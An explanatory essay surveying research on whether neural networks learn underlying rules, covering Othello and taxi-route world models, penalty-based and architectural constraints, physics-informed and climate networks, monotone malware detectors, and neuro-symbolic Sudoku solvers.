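The networks fitted small training sets perfectly but did no better than chance on new rows. With enough data, test accuracy jumped to 100%. The most successful design, MLP-Mixer, needed about 5,000 examples for the simplest version and ten times as many for each added neighbour.

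Perfect test accuracy did not show whether the networks had learned the rule, because a network could also score 100% by memorising the answer to every relevant combination. In the simplest version, only the pointer and the chosen digit matter, so there are 100 such combinations, and each appears about 50 times in 5,000 examples. The ratio of examples to combinations stays the same as neighbours are added.

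Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some combinations out of training. With two neighbours, for example, training never included adding the digits 0, 1 and 2, in any order. Networks tested only on the missing combinations scored 100%, which memorisation can't explain. However, the researchers excluded runs in which training had failed, and they withheld only 6 of the 1,000 possible three-digit groups.

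A different gap in the training data led to a complete failure. In a version of the task with pictures, four handwritten digits form a square, and the top left digit, the pointer, indicates which of the other three is the answer. The training pictures never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and each of the other two positions lacked certain digits too. Two convolutional networks learned these pictures perfectly but scored below chance on test pictures that had the missing digits in those positions. They had learned that the answer is never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer indicates the top right, which was true of every training picture.

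Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, offer a possible explanation. Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and a learner has seen only diamonds of both colours. A green circle should be a dax. Seeing purple circles as well doesn't change that, but the green circle now resembles a dax in colour and a fep in shape. Standard neural networks tended to judge by overall resemblance, so training them on purple circles too made them less accurate on green ones.

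### Othello from lists of moves

The board game Othello is a harder test because the legal moves depend on the position, which changes with every move. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as C5, and was given neither the board nor the rules. In new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained another network without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was 0.02%.

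The researchers also trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the board from the main network's internal signals. It misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when it read an untrained network. Next they altered the signals so that, according to the probe, one square had changed. The main network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The method worked just as well for boards that can't occur in a legal game. This is strong evidence against the third premise, since no training game could have contained such boards.

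Other researchers confirmed and refined the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board is easier to read if each disc counts as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense because the same rule then applies on every turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

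Researchers still disagree about what kind of procedure the network uses. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. Researchers who examined these steps more closely found many small local checks, which some call a "bag of heuristics". But an ordinary program for finding legal moves also consists of local checks, one for each square and direction, and it might look equally disorderly if a computer ran them all at once.

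The choice of measure also affects how well the network seems to follow the rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its first choice. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. Simple probes of the network's internal signals could detect whether a move was legal and which rule it broke. A measure of how much the signals changed from move to move, which needed no labelled examples, ranked illegal moves above legal ones about 68% of the time, or 75% after further processing. Such a measure might provide the warning that brittle systems lack, but this one also uses later moves, so the warning would come late.

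In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks could use the board for tasks other than predicting moves. They trained a transformer on Othello and then gave it small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. When two games led to the same board, it gave matching answers no more reliably than an untrained network given the same tasks. When the boards differed, it was worse than the untrained network at telling them apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. It tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. It had been trained only to predict moves, and the differences between such boards matter less for that.

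### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa and colleagues had earlier trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained slight variations on them, and a third contained random walks through the streets.

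At least 96% of the routes the models produced were possible, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing a model's next turn with another legal one. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still possible from start to finish.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
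|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training set averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include at least one, and about a third failed. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make the model fail in most cases.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. Even the random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route model scored 0.10. The map they drew from the random-walk model's routes included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map.

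Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk model and concluded instead that it had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on it. From the model's internal signals, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and they could usually also tell which intersection came next after a given turn. When they changed the signal for the taxi's location, the model chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new place.

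The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. The signal for the current position weakens late in a long route that is still far from its destination, a situation rare in training, and the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of ordinary routes without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the weakened signal explains only some of the failures.

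The shortest-route model had no such map, because its signals identified only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. It was also smaller than the random-walk model and was trained on far fewer routes, 2.9 million compared with 91 million. But the model trained on variations of shortest routes was as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 31 million routes, and its signals identified only 17.1% of intersections. The variety of the routes therefore seems to have mattered more than their number. Similarly, Li and colleagues' Othello network made far more illegal moves when they trained it on championship games, in which experts avoid most of the legal moves, although there were also far fewer of these games.

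### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

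They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G · m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions for our own solar system were poor. The researchers also trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five different samples, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

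The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The orbit of a planet much lighter than its sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so a record of positions contains little information about that mass, which the formula requires. This could explain the strange formulas across many solar systems. It explains the failure in our own solar system less convincingly, because each planet's mass is fixed there and the network was given some of the correct forces.

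The network may not have needed to learn gravity for its original task. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each one followed an ellipse. Kepler described such orbits accurately before Newton explained them. A network can continue an ellipse without representing a force, just as the Othello network could predict moves without distinguishing every board. High accuracy on one task is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a rule that would be useful for another.

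### The bitter lesson

The best-known general case for leaving rules out is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton drew on the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a field into their programs.
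2. This helps in the short term.
3. In the long term, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, two general methods that improve as computing power becomes cheaper.

The first two steps fit the expert systems of the 1980s. The second step already gives some users a reason to add rules, because a hospital or weather service has to work with the data and computers it has now.

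The third step depends on the data growing along with the computing power. The weather networks trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast them, and faster processors would not have added any to the record. Pointer Value Retrieval shows how much data a network can need to learn a rule that a programmer can write in one line. If the need for data kept growing tenfold with each neighbour, a version with eight neighbours would take 500 billion examples, more than the 100 billion different rows of 11 digits that exist.

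A reply to the fourth step is that general methods often contain more knowledge than their names suggest, as convolutional networks and AlphaZero do.

But this reply doesn't distinguish hand-written rules that define a game, such as which chess moves are legal and who has won, from hand-written advice on how to win, such as "control the centre". Sutton's examples mostly concern advice, and the lesson is that programs will do better without it as computing power grows. That is no reason to expect that programs will stop needing a definition of success. Because the lesson is a generalisation from history, it also can't be used to predict when learned programs will outperform those given advice in a particular field.

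Developers now train many language models on mathematics and programming problems using automatic checkers. The model produces many attempts, a conventional program tests the code or checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This supports Sutton's view of advice, because the models find their own methods, which have led to new computer-verified mathematical proofs. It counts against the stronger view that hand-written rules are unnecessary, because people wrote the checker's rules for what counts as success. Since these models don't learn from examples alone, their achievements don't refute the argument against systems that do.

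## Rules built into training or architecture

The taxi and bracket experiments show that trained systems often fail to learn the intended rule. Designers who know the rule can build it into the system in two ways. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, so that training favours parameters that satisfy the rule. A hard constraint builds the rule into the network's architecture, so that it holds for any choice of parameters. *Hybrid modeling design patterns* explains that hard constraints apply during both training and use, while soft constraints typically apply only during training.

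A hard constraint guarantees that every output obeys the rule, even on unfamiliar inputs, while a soft constraint doesn't guarantee this even on the training examples. Neither kind guarantees a correct answer. A network that gave the same correctly filled Sudoku grid for every puzzle would never repeat a digit in a row, but it would solve almost none of the puzzles.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

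With a soft constraint, training minimises

loss = error + λ × violation,

where the designer chooses the weight λ. Suppose that for some input the examples suggest the answer d, the rule requires r, and both terms are squared differences. The loss for an answer y is then (y − d)² + λ(y − r)², which is lowest at

y = (d + λr)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the answer is halfway between the examples and the rule. With λ = 10, it is 91% of the way to the rule, and no finite λ makes it reach the rule exactly. If the examples already obey the rule, d equals r, but the penalty can still help select among functions that fit the examples equally well.

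Violations of a logical rule are harder to measure, because a network usually outputs probabilities rather than yes or no answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed treating each output as an independent toss of a coin weighted by its probability. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tosses obey the rule.

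Take the rule that exactly one of three labels is true, and a network that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The tosses can obey the rule in three ways:

- only the first label is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only the second is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The rule holds with probability 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.54. If the network gives more confident probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.20, whether or not the label given 0.9 is correct.

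Because the semantic loss doesn't depend on the right answer, it also works on examples without labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, only 100 of them labelled. The semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, because it pushed the network to make a definite choice for every unlabelled digit. When all the digits had labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.4%. The network already fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and those labels all obeyed the rule, so the penalty was nearly always zero.

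The semantic loss made more difference when the rule was complicated. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path across a four-by-four grid with some connections missing, by marking each connection as part of the path or not. Without the semantic loss, it marked 86% of connections correctly, but only 7% of its answers were unbroken paths between the right points. Adding the semantic loss raised that share to 70%. The share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%, while accuracy on single connections fell slightly, to 83%.

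### Where a penalty stops working

Training can calculate a penalty only for the inputs it uses. A physics-informed neural network, for example, represents the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature at each place and time. Its loss penalises violations of the equation at a set of chosen points and mismatches with the known starting conditions.

Suppose a colony of bacteria starts at size 1 and grows at a rate equal to its size y, so that y′ = y. The solution is y = eᵗ, which reaches 2.72 at t = 1. If training checks the equation only at t = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, a network's output can start at 1, drop to 0 before the first check and stay there. At every checked point, y and y′ are both 0, so the equation holds and the loss is zero, even though the network predicts that the colony dies out.

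Choosing new points at random throughout training would expose the sudden drop, but it would not test the equation after t = 1. There, a ReLU network could leave the correct curve and continue in a straight line, as in the x² task.

Physics-informed networks can also fail at the points where training checks the equation. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues tested these networks on equations for how a substance is carried along, spreads or reacts. The networks solved easy versions but failed on slightly harder ones, such as those with a faster flow. The same networks found the right solution when training began with a slow flow and gradually sped it up, so they were able to represent it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the penalty for violating the equation had made the loss very hard to minimise.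 Adding a correct law can therefore make training harder, even though it rules out wrong answers.

### Driving scenes that break the rules

In a test on driving videos, ordinary networks often broke simple rules, and adding a penalty may do little to prevent this. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) used 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark road users and traffic lights, and each box has some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules for the labels, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists others, such as that a motorbike can't be a bus and a traffic light can't turn left. The rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

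Every box in the data obeyed all 243 rules, but more than 90% of the predictions from each of six leading video models broke at least one. A typical prediction broke about two. More accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules.

Many of these violations probably came from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. One rule requires every box to contain some kind of road user or traffic light, and another requires everything except a traffic light to have a location. A model that reported no labels would break only these two rules. The violation rate was also highest, at 99%, when a label needed a score above 0.9 to count, which is when the models report the fewest labels. But all six models sometimes labelled a light both red and green.

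Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss. They measured violations with fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and they tried three versions of it. If a model gives "red" a score of 0.8 and "green" 0.7, the rule "not red or not green" is true to these degrees:

- product version: 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44
- Gödel version: the larger of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.3
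- Łukasiewicz version: 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

The penalty is the shortfall from 1, added up over all the rules and multiplied by a weight of 1, 10 or 100.

For each of the six models, at least one version of the penalty improved accuracy on the standard measure, by 0.1 to 1.4 points on scores of about 30 out of 100. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers tried nine combinations of version and weight for each model and reported the best weight for each version. The largest weight was never the best. No penalty significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the rules, but correcting the outputs afterwards did.

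It is unclear why a penalty helped so much with grid paths and so little here. One possible reason is that fuzzy measures depend on how a rule is written, while the semantic loss gives the same value for any two statements that mean the same thing. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one label is true", one always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could guide training.

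### Conservation laws in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns of air that are too wide to show individual clouds. Some researchers train networks to estimate the effect of clouds and rising air within each column. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), the network takes in 304 numbers and returns 218. The inputs and outputs must together satisfy four equations for the conservation of mass, energy and radiation.

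In the hard version, the network predicts all but four of the outputs, and fixed equations supply the rest. For example, if 100 units of energy enter and three outputs must share them, the network might predict 50 and 30, and the equations would set the third output to 20. The total is right for any input, in any climate, because it is calculated rather than learned. The shares can still be wrong. If they should have been 70, 20 and 10, the total would still be 100, but 20 units would be in the wrong outputs.

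The study also tested a soft version, which penalized the network for breaking the laws. As the penalty's weight increased, the network obeyed the laws more closely but predicted less accurately. The hard version obeyed the laws to the limit of the computer's precision and predicted about as well as a network without constraints. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports no loss of performance, and the constraints also reduced errors in the outputs they affected most.

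*Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019) tested neural networks in a climate 4 degrees warmer than the one they were trained on. The hard version, with conservation built into its architecture, and a soft version, trained with a very small penalty for violating conservation, both did better there than a network without constraints. The soft version was also the most accurate in the original climate, which surprised the researchers, but only the hard version guarantees conservation in the warmer climate.

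### Forces that come from an energy

Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on each atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating this many times. Networks can now replace much of the expensive physics in the force calculation. Many of them first predict the energy E of an arrangement of atoms and then calculate the force from its slope. For one atom moving along a line, the force is

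F = −dE/dx.

This guarantees conservation of energy. The total energy of an atom with mass m and speed v is ½mv² + E. If a is the acceleration, the total changes at the rate mva + v·dE/dx. Since ma = F, the rate equals v(F + dE/dx), which is zero. The proof works for any smooth function E, even a badly wrong one. The atoms may end up in the wrong places, but their total energy stays constant, apart from small errors due to the finite steps.

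A network that predicts forces directly lacks this protection. Suppose its only error is a small extra force e that always pushes an atom anticlockwise around a circle of radius r. The atom then gains 2πre of energy on every lap. The error would look negligible in an ordinary accuracy test, but a long simulation may contain millions of steps, and the atom would keep speeding up. A force calculated from an energy can't cause this, because that energy is the same whenever the atom returns to its starting point.

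Predicting forces directly is faster than calculating them from the slope of the energy, and some researchers have argued that networks can learn energy conservation from examples. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) tested this idea in *The dark side of the forces*. They found that simulations with direct forces could become unstable, and that searches for a molecule's most stable shape might not settle on a well-defined answer. Networks can learn fairly well from data that rotating a molecule should rotate the forces on it, but energy conservation proved hard to learn, monitor and correct. They suggest combining direct forces, for speed, with an energy-based model that keeps the simulation stable.

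### Inputs that stay familiar in a warmer climate

Designers can also put physical knowledge into the inputs. In the YY and YZ puzzle, encoding the letters differently changed how networks treated letters they had never seen. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) applied a similar idea to networks that estimate the effects of clouds and rising air.

Humidity is an example. Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 20 grams of water vapour at 25°C and about 32 grams at 33°C. Air that is 80% full therefore contains about 16 grams at 25°C and 26 grams at 33°C. A network trained on data from the cooler climate may have had no examples with 26 grams, but it has had many at 80%. The percentage is also a better predictor of what happens next than the amount of vapour, because whether clouds form depends largely on how close the air is to being full.

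The researchers trained networks on a simulated cold climate and tested them on a warm one. With the raw inputs, the average squared error in the warm tropics was about ten times as large as in the cold climate. When they rewrote three of the inputs in this way (humidity, temperature and the heat carried upwards by evaporation), the error fell to within about 25% of the error of a network trained directly on the warm climate.

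Rewriting the inputs guarantees nothing about the outputs. It helps by making new cases more like the training data, so it works only if the rewritten inputs stay within the range seen in training and still contain the information the network needs. Choosing those inputs required knowledge of physics. The training examples were the same as before, so a lack of data alone does not explain why the network failed with the raw inputs.

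### Malware detectors and harmless additions

Attackers often try to fool malware detectors by adding harmless-looking material to a malicious program without changing what it does. The relevant rule is that such additions must never make the program look safe.

Many malware detectors give each feature of a program a weight and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a malicious program scores 5 and the threshold is 4. If the detector gives a weight of −0.5 to features common in harmless programs, adding three of them lowers the score to 3.5 and the program gets through. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman et al., 2018) prevents this by forbidding negative weights, so adding features cannot lower the score.

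A detector with this property is monotone, meaning its score can't decrease unless a feature does. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* that the choice of features matters too. They examined which features in 13 categories an attacker could change easily, and in which direction. They kept all or part of eight categories and dropped those that attackers could change freely. Their detector found 62% of malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. This was about 13% less than an ordinary detector, a loss they called the cost of security.

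Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a detector resists a given set of changes by an attacker if its feature extraction and scoring are both monotone, meaning that those changes can't lower any feature and raising a feature can't lower the score. They also proved a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector with suitably transformed features.

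The experiments show what happens when only the features or only the network is monotone. One widely used feature set includes proportions, which fall when someone adds other material. With these features, a monotone network resisted the test attacks on 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, so the constraint did harm when the features did not fit it. With 40 features chosen to be hard to reduce, the monotone network resisted every attack, but its AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network also resisted every attack in the test, although it is not guaranteed to resist others.

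The constraint must also cover the whole network. *Mal2GCN* (2021) notes that later studies fooled Fleshman and colleagues' main malware detector by adding content. The paper's own detector had two parts and was fully resistant only when both had non-negative weights. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found the same with a network for Android apps. Constraining only its last layer left it as easy to fool as before, because additions could still lower the signals reaching that layer.

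### What the guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues compared several detector designs on 224,965 apps from four years, updating each detector monthly. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column gives the share of malware detected by the ordinary version that evaded it after the strongest attack. This attack, which could only add material to an app, never worked against a monotone version.

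| Design | F1, ordinary (%) | F1, monotone (%) | Attacks that fooled the ordinary version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100 |
| Network that adds up its features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100 |
| Network that keeps the largest values | 48.1 | 38.4 | 97 |

Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they can't use evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, plus some that suggest it's harmless, a monotone detector has to give it at least as high a malware score. This problem affected 32% of the malware with the 10,000 features that most of the detectors used, and 3% with all available features.

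The last design in the table also loses less performance because its constraint covers less of the network. It converts each feature into a list of numbers separately, then keeps the largest number in each position. Adding features can never lower these maximums, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. The monotone version did slightly better than the ordinary network that adds up its features.

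Whether the monotone version is the better choice depends on how many attackers there are. Without attacks, the ordinary version of the last design scored almost 10 points higher. When attackers altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly updates, the ordinary version's score fell to 37% or 30%, depending on how far the attackers went, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4%.

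In late 2018, Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service, where they run alongside ordinary ones. The monotone models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove suspicious features or tamper with the training data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone detectors were the strongest against insertions, but that networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions did better against attackers who could make any change.

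### Manipulated and unfamiliar images

Attackers can also fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Knowledge about objects might help, because a no-entry sign still has the right shape and symbol even if the network mistakes its colour for blue. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) studied systems in which a neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit uses them to classify the object. The circuit models which attributes go with which class.

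Chen and Zhao proved a limit on how much an attack on the pictures can change the system's answer. The limit depends only on the network that recognises attributes, so the circuit adds no weakness of its own, but it doesn't correct the network's mistakes either. To correct those mistakes, they changed how the network and circuit work together. The new version groups each valid combination of attributes with similar invalid ones. For example, if 11111 and 22222 were the only valid combinations, it would treat 11122 as a misreading of 11111. If valid combinations for different classes differ in at least d attributes, the new version can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

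In a test with pictures of five handwritten digits, the attacker tried to change how the network read one digit. At one strength of attack, the original system's accuracy fell below 40%, while the new version's stayed above 80%. Both were over 99% accurate without an attack. However, the test used only combinations that differed from one another in all five digits. If every combination were valid, two could differ in just one digit, and the method could correct no errors. The protection depends on redundancy, which only some real objects have.

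On traffic signs, the new version's advantage over the original largely disappeared. An attack on one attribute often changed the others too, which the researchers put down to shortcuts. For example, all diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, so the network may have used shape to judge colour. Training on manipulated pictures weakened these links and made both versions more robust.

Rules can also help a system recognise that an input is unfamiliar. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Separate networks recognise a sign's type, colour and shape. Each rule in the Markov logic network has a weight learned from familiar examples, and breaking the rule adds that weight to the input's unfamiliarity score. Breaking the stop-sign rule added about 4.9. The system can also report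 which rule an input broke.

The measure of success was the AUC, here the probability that an unfamiliar picture scores higher than a familiar one. On traffic signs, the rules alone reached 86%. An existing method that combines several networks reached 99.80%, and adding the rules raised this to 99.89%. With the system catching 95% of unfamiliar pictures, the rules also cut false alarms from 0.86% to 0.54%. The rules helped all eight existing methods in the test, although the one that gained most had started at only 84%.

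The benefit depended on separate networks for type, colour and shape. When the three shared most of their parameters, adding the weighted rules lowered the AUC from 99.1% to 98.9%. Strictly enforcing the same rules lowered it to 57%. A shared network probably makes related mistakes about all three properties, so its errors are less likely to break a rule.

### What a wrong rule does

With a soft constraint, a wrong rule pulls the answer away from the truth by an amount that more data doesn't reduce. In the penalty formula, λ = 1 puts the answer halfway between the examples and the rule, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. A hard constraint prevents the network from learning any exception to the rule.

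A designer might build the law for a falling stone, which falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds, into a network and then use the network to predict how far a skydiver falls. After 60 seconds, it would predict about 17,600 metres. Air resistance limits a skydiver to roughly 55 metres per second, so the true distance is nearer 3,100 metres. A network without the law that learned from the first 20 seconds of the fall and continued in a straight line would be almost exactly right.

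Mistakes in the data make it harder to tell whether a rule is wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, even though it was true, because some boxes had both labels by mistake. Keeping the rule would have meant correcting the labels or training the models on conflicting information.

A rule about attackers can also be wrong. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures among their features because they thought attackers would struggle to get malware signed by a trusted organisation. Microsoft reports that some attackers get their malware signed by posing as legitimate businesses, so its monotone models ignore signatures. The mathematical guarantee holds in both cases, but it covers only the changes the designers thought attackers could make.

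Kirchheim and Ortmeier's second test, on photographs of faces, gives the clearest measurement of the harm. Few strict rules hold for faces, so a program searched 702 candidates for rules that helped to detect unfamiliar pictures. It chose some that are plainly false, such as "everyone is young" and "anyone wearing heavy make-up has grey hair". The existing method had an AUC of 83% without rules. Strict logical rules reduced it to 54%, little better than guessing, because a single violation was enough to reject a picture. Weighted rules raised it to 90%. A false rule could have a small weight, or even a negative one, in which case breaking it made a face score as more normal.

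## Rules enforced by a separate checker

A rule can also stay outside the network, in a conventional program that checks the network's answers before anyone uses them. For example, one of the models that learned SimpleLogic named the next rule to apply, and a program confirmed that the rule applied. Researchers call a system neuro-symbolic if it combines a neural network with a program that reasons with explicit rules.

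### Propose, check and fall back

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend an arrangement with three parts. A network f proposes an answer to a problem x, and a checker tests this answer against the rules. If the answer fails, a solver g takes over, which is a conventional program that searches for an answer by applying the rules. The user receives

- f(x), if f(x) passes the check
- g(x), otherwise.

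In the full version, the checker also reports what is wrong, such as two 5s in row 3. The network then gets a fixed number of further attempts before the solver takes over.

Every returned answer comes from either the network or the solver. An answer from the network must first pass the checker, which is sound, so it accepts only answers that obey the rules. The solver is also sound, so its answers obey the rules too. The violation rate is therefore zero. If a problem has no solution, the solver returns a proof that none exists.

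The proof holds for any network. Even if the network guessed at random, the system would be just as safe, although nearly every problem would go to the solver. A change in the inputs can therefore make the system slower but can't make it break a rule.

The method works only if people can write the rule in a form that a program can test, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and the checker accepts only answers that satisfy the rule. Sudoku meets all three conditions. The checker confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains nine different digits, and that the given digits are unchanged.

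Computer code often fails the third condition. Kong and colleagues cite a system in which GPT-4 wrote programs and the tests for them, and tried again when a program failed. Its success rate rose from 80% to 91%. These tests were not a sound checker, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on untested inputs.

Even when the guarantee holds, the network may not be worth using. According to Kong and colleagues' figures, a network takes about 10 milliseconds to propose a Sudoku grid, while a fast solver needs about 0.04 milliseconds for the hardest puzzles. If the network fails on 10.5% of puzzles, using it first saves time only when the solver takes longer than 10/0.895, or about 11 milliseconds. For typed Sudoku puzzles, the solver alone would be faster. Adding a network makes more sense when solving is slow, or when the input is a photograph that the solver can't read.

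### Sudoku with fewer given digits

Kong and colleagues chose Sudoku because they could change the puzzles without changing the rules. Their first example is SATNet, a network with a layer designed to learn logical constraints from examples. It solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range used in training, but 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a later network built from artificial oscillators, solved 89.5% of the puzzles with 17 to 34.

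*SATNet* (2019) reports that an ordinary convolutional network solved at most 0.04% of new puzzles, and that SATNet still scored 98.3% when the researchers rearranged the cells of every board. They took this as evidence that SATNet "truly learns the rules of the game" instead of local patterns. However, rearranging the cells does not change the number of given digits, so it could not reveal the weakness found in the later test.

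The fall does not prove that the networks have not learned the rules either. Puzzles with fewer given digits usually need more search, and a person who knows the rules can still fail to solve a hard one. AKOrN scored 89.5% by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and choosing among them, but solved 51.7% with a single attempt. The extra attempts involved no further training, so many of its first failures were probably failures of search.

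Kong and colleagues use NeurASP to solve Sudoku puzzles. A network reads the handwritten digits, and a solver that has been given the rules fills in the grid. NeurASP needed 25 training examples, and its solutions broke no rules, given the digits the network read. A network called RRN, which had to learn the rules, needed 216,000 examples.

One system learned to recognise digits and the other learned to solve puzzles. NeurASP's design also guarantees its perfect record. Kong and colleagues reply that the difference between the tasks is the advantage, because writing down the rules removes the hard part of the learning problem. This is a good reason to use a solver when the rules are known, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can learn them.

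The solver also depends on the digits being read correctly. The SATNet puzzles have about 36 given digits on average. A reader that gets 99% of digits right would read all 36 correctly in only about 70% of puzzles, and in the rest the solver would apply the rules to misread digits. *Casper* (2026) describes a longer pipeline that blanks out cells it rates as unreliable before the solver starts, and that recovers from almost 95% of the reader's errors.

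### Has any network passed the refutation test?

Kong and colleagues say a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules in less than 1% of cases on an out-of-distribution test fixed in advance. The system would have to do this without using a solver or checker when answering, and without an architecture that enforces the rules of the task.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) report the closest result on the same Sudoku test in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*. In their network, each cell of the grid repeatedly exchanges signals with only its immediate neighbours. They trained it on puzzles with at least 31 given digits. It solved 66.1% of the harder puzzles in a single run, and 98.5% when it made 2,048 runs and returned the grid with the highest confidence. The 1.5% failure rate narrowly misses the target but is a seventh of AKOrN's. The result also weakens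 Kong and colleagues' claim that more computing can't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the grid with the highest confidence was usually correct, though high confidence didn't prove it.

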